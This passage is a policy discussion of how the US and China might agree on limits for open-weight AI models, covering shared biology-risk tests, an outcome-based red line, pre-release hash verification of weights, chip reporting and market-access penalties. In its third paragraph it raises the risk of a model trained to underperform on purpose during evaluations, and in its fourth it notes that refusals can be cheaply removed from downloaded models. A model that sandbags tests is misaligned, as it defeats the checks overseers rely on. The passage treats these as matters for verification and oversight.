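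Governments would first need shared tests. Different evaluators have reached different conclusions about the same model, and an agreement would be fragile if each government could choose the result it preferred. A common procedure could specify the attacker's skill and budget and require evaluators to retrain the model before testing it. British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. Chinese and American evaluators could agree on a method and compare scores without exchanging their most sensitive biology questions, though each side would need some assurance that the other's questions were hard enough.

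A shared red line would tie the test results to a decision. It should be defined by a fixed outcome, such as an amateur's chance of completing a specific kind of attack, because a limit based on the best existing model would change with every release. Hedlin argues that such an agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open models, since each would then give up something similar. If only Chinese labs had models near the line, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the limit was meant to hold back its industry.

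Weights are published openly, so a breach would be easy to notice, but it could not be reversed, so the useful check comes before release. An inspector could test the exact file a developer planned to publish and record its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone could then confirm that the published weights were the ones tested. The inspector would also need to be assured that the developer had not trained the model to perform badly on purpose, and would have to keep the weights secure during testing.

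Gomes proposes checking chips as well, under an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips with special security features could report what kind of training they had done and limit large unapproved runs. Such reports could reveal a secret attempt to build a frontier model, but existing chips lack these features and constant reporting would threaten users' privacy. Chip checks would also be a poor defence against someone removing the refusals from a downloaded model, because this takes very little computation.

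An agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on safety tests for all models, open and closed. MacCarthy argues that exempting open models gives up this bargaining power. The penalty would work best on companies that sell to Americans and would hardly affect a developer that publishes anonymously or serves only its own government. Cheaper training will let more developers reach any fixed red line, so the two governments would eventually have to include other countries or have defences ready before those developers could publish.
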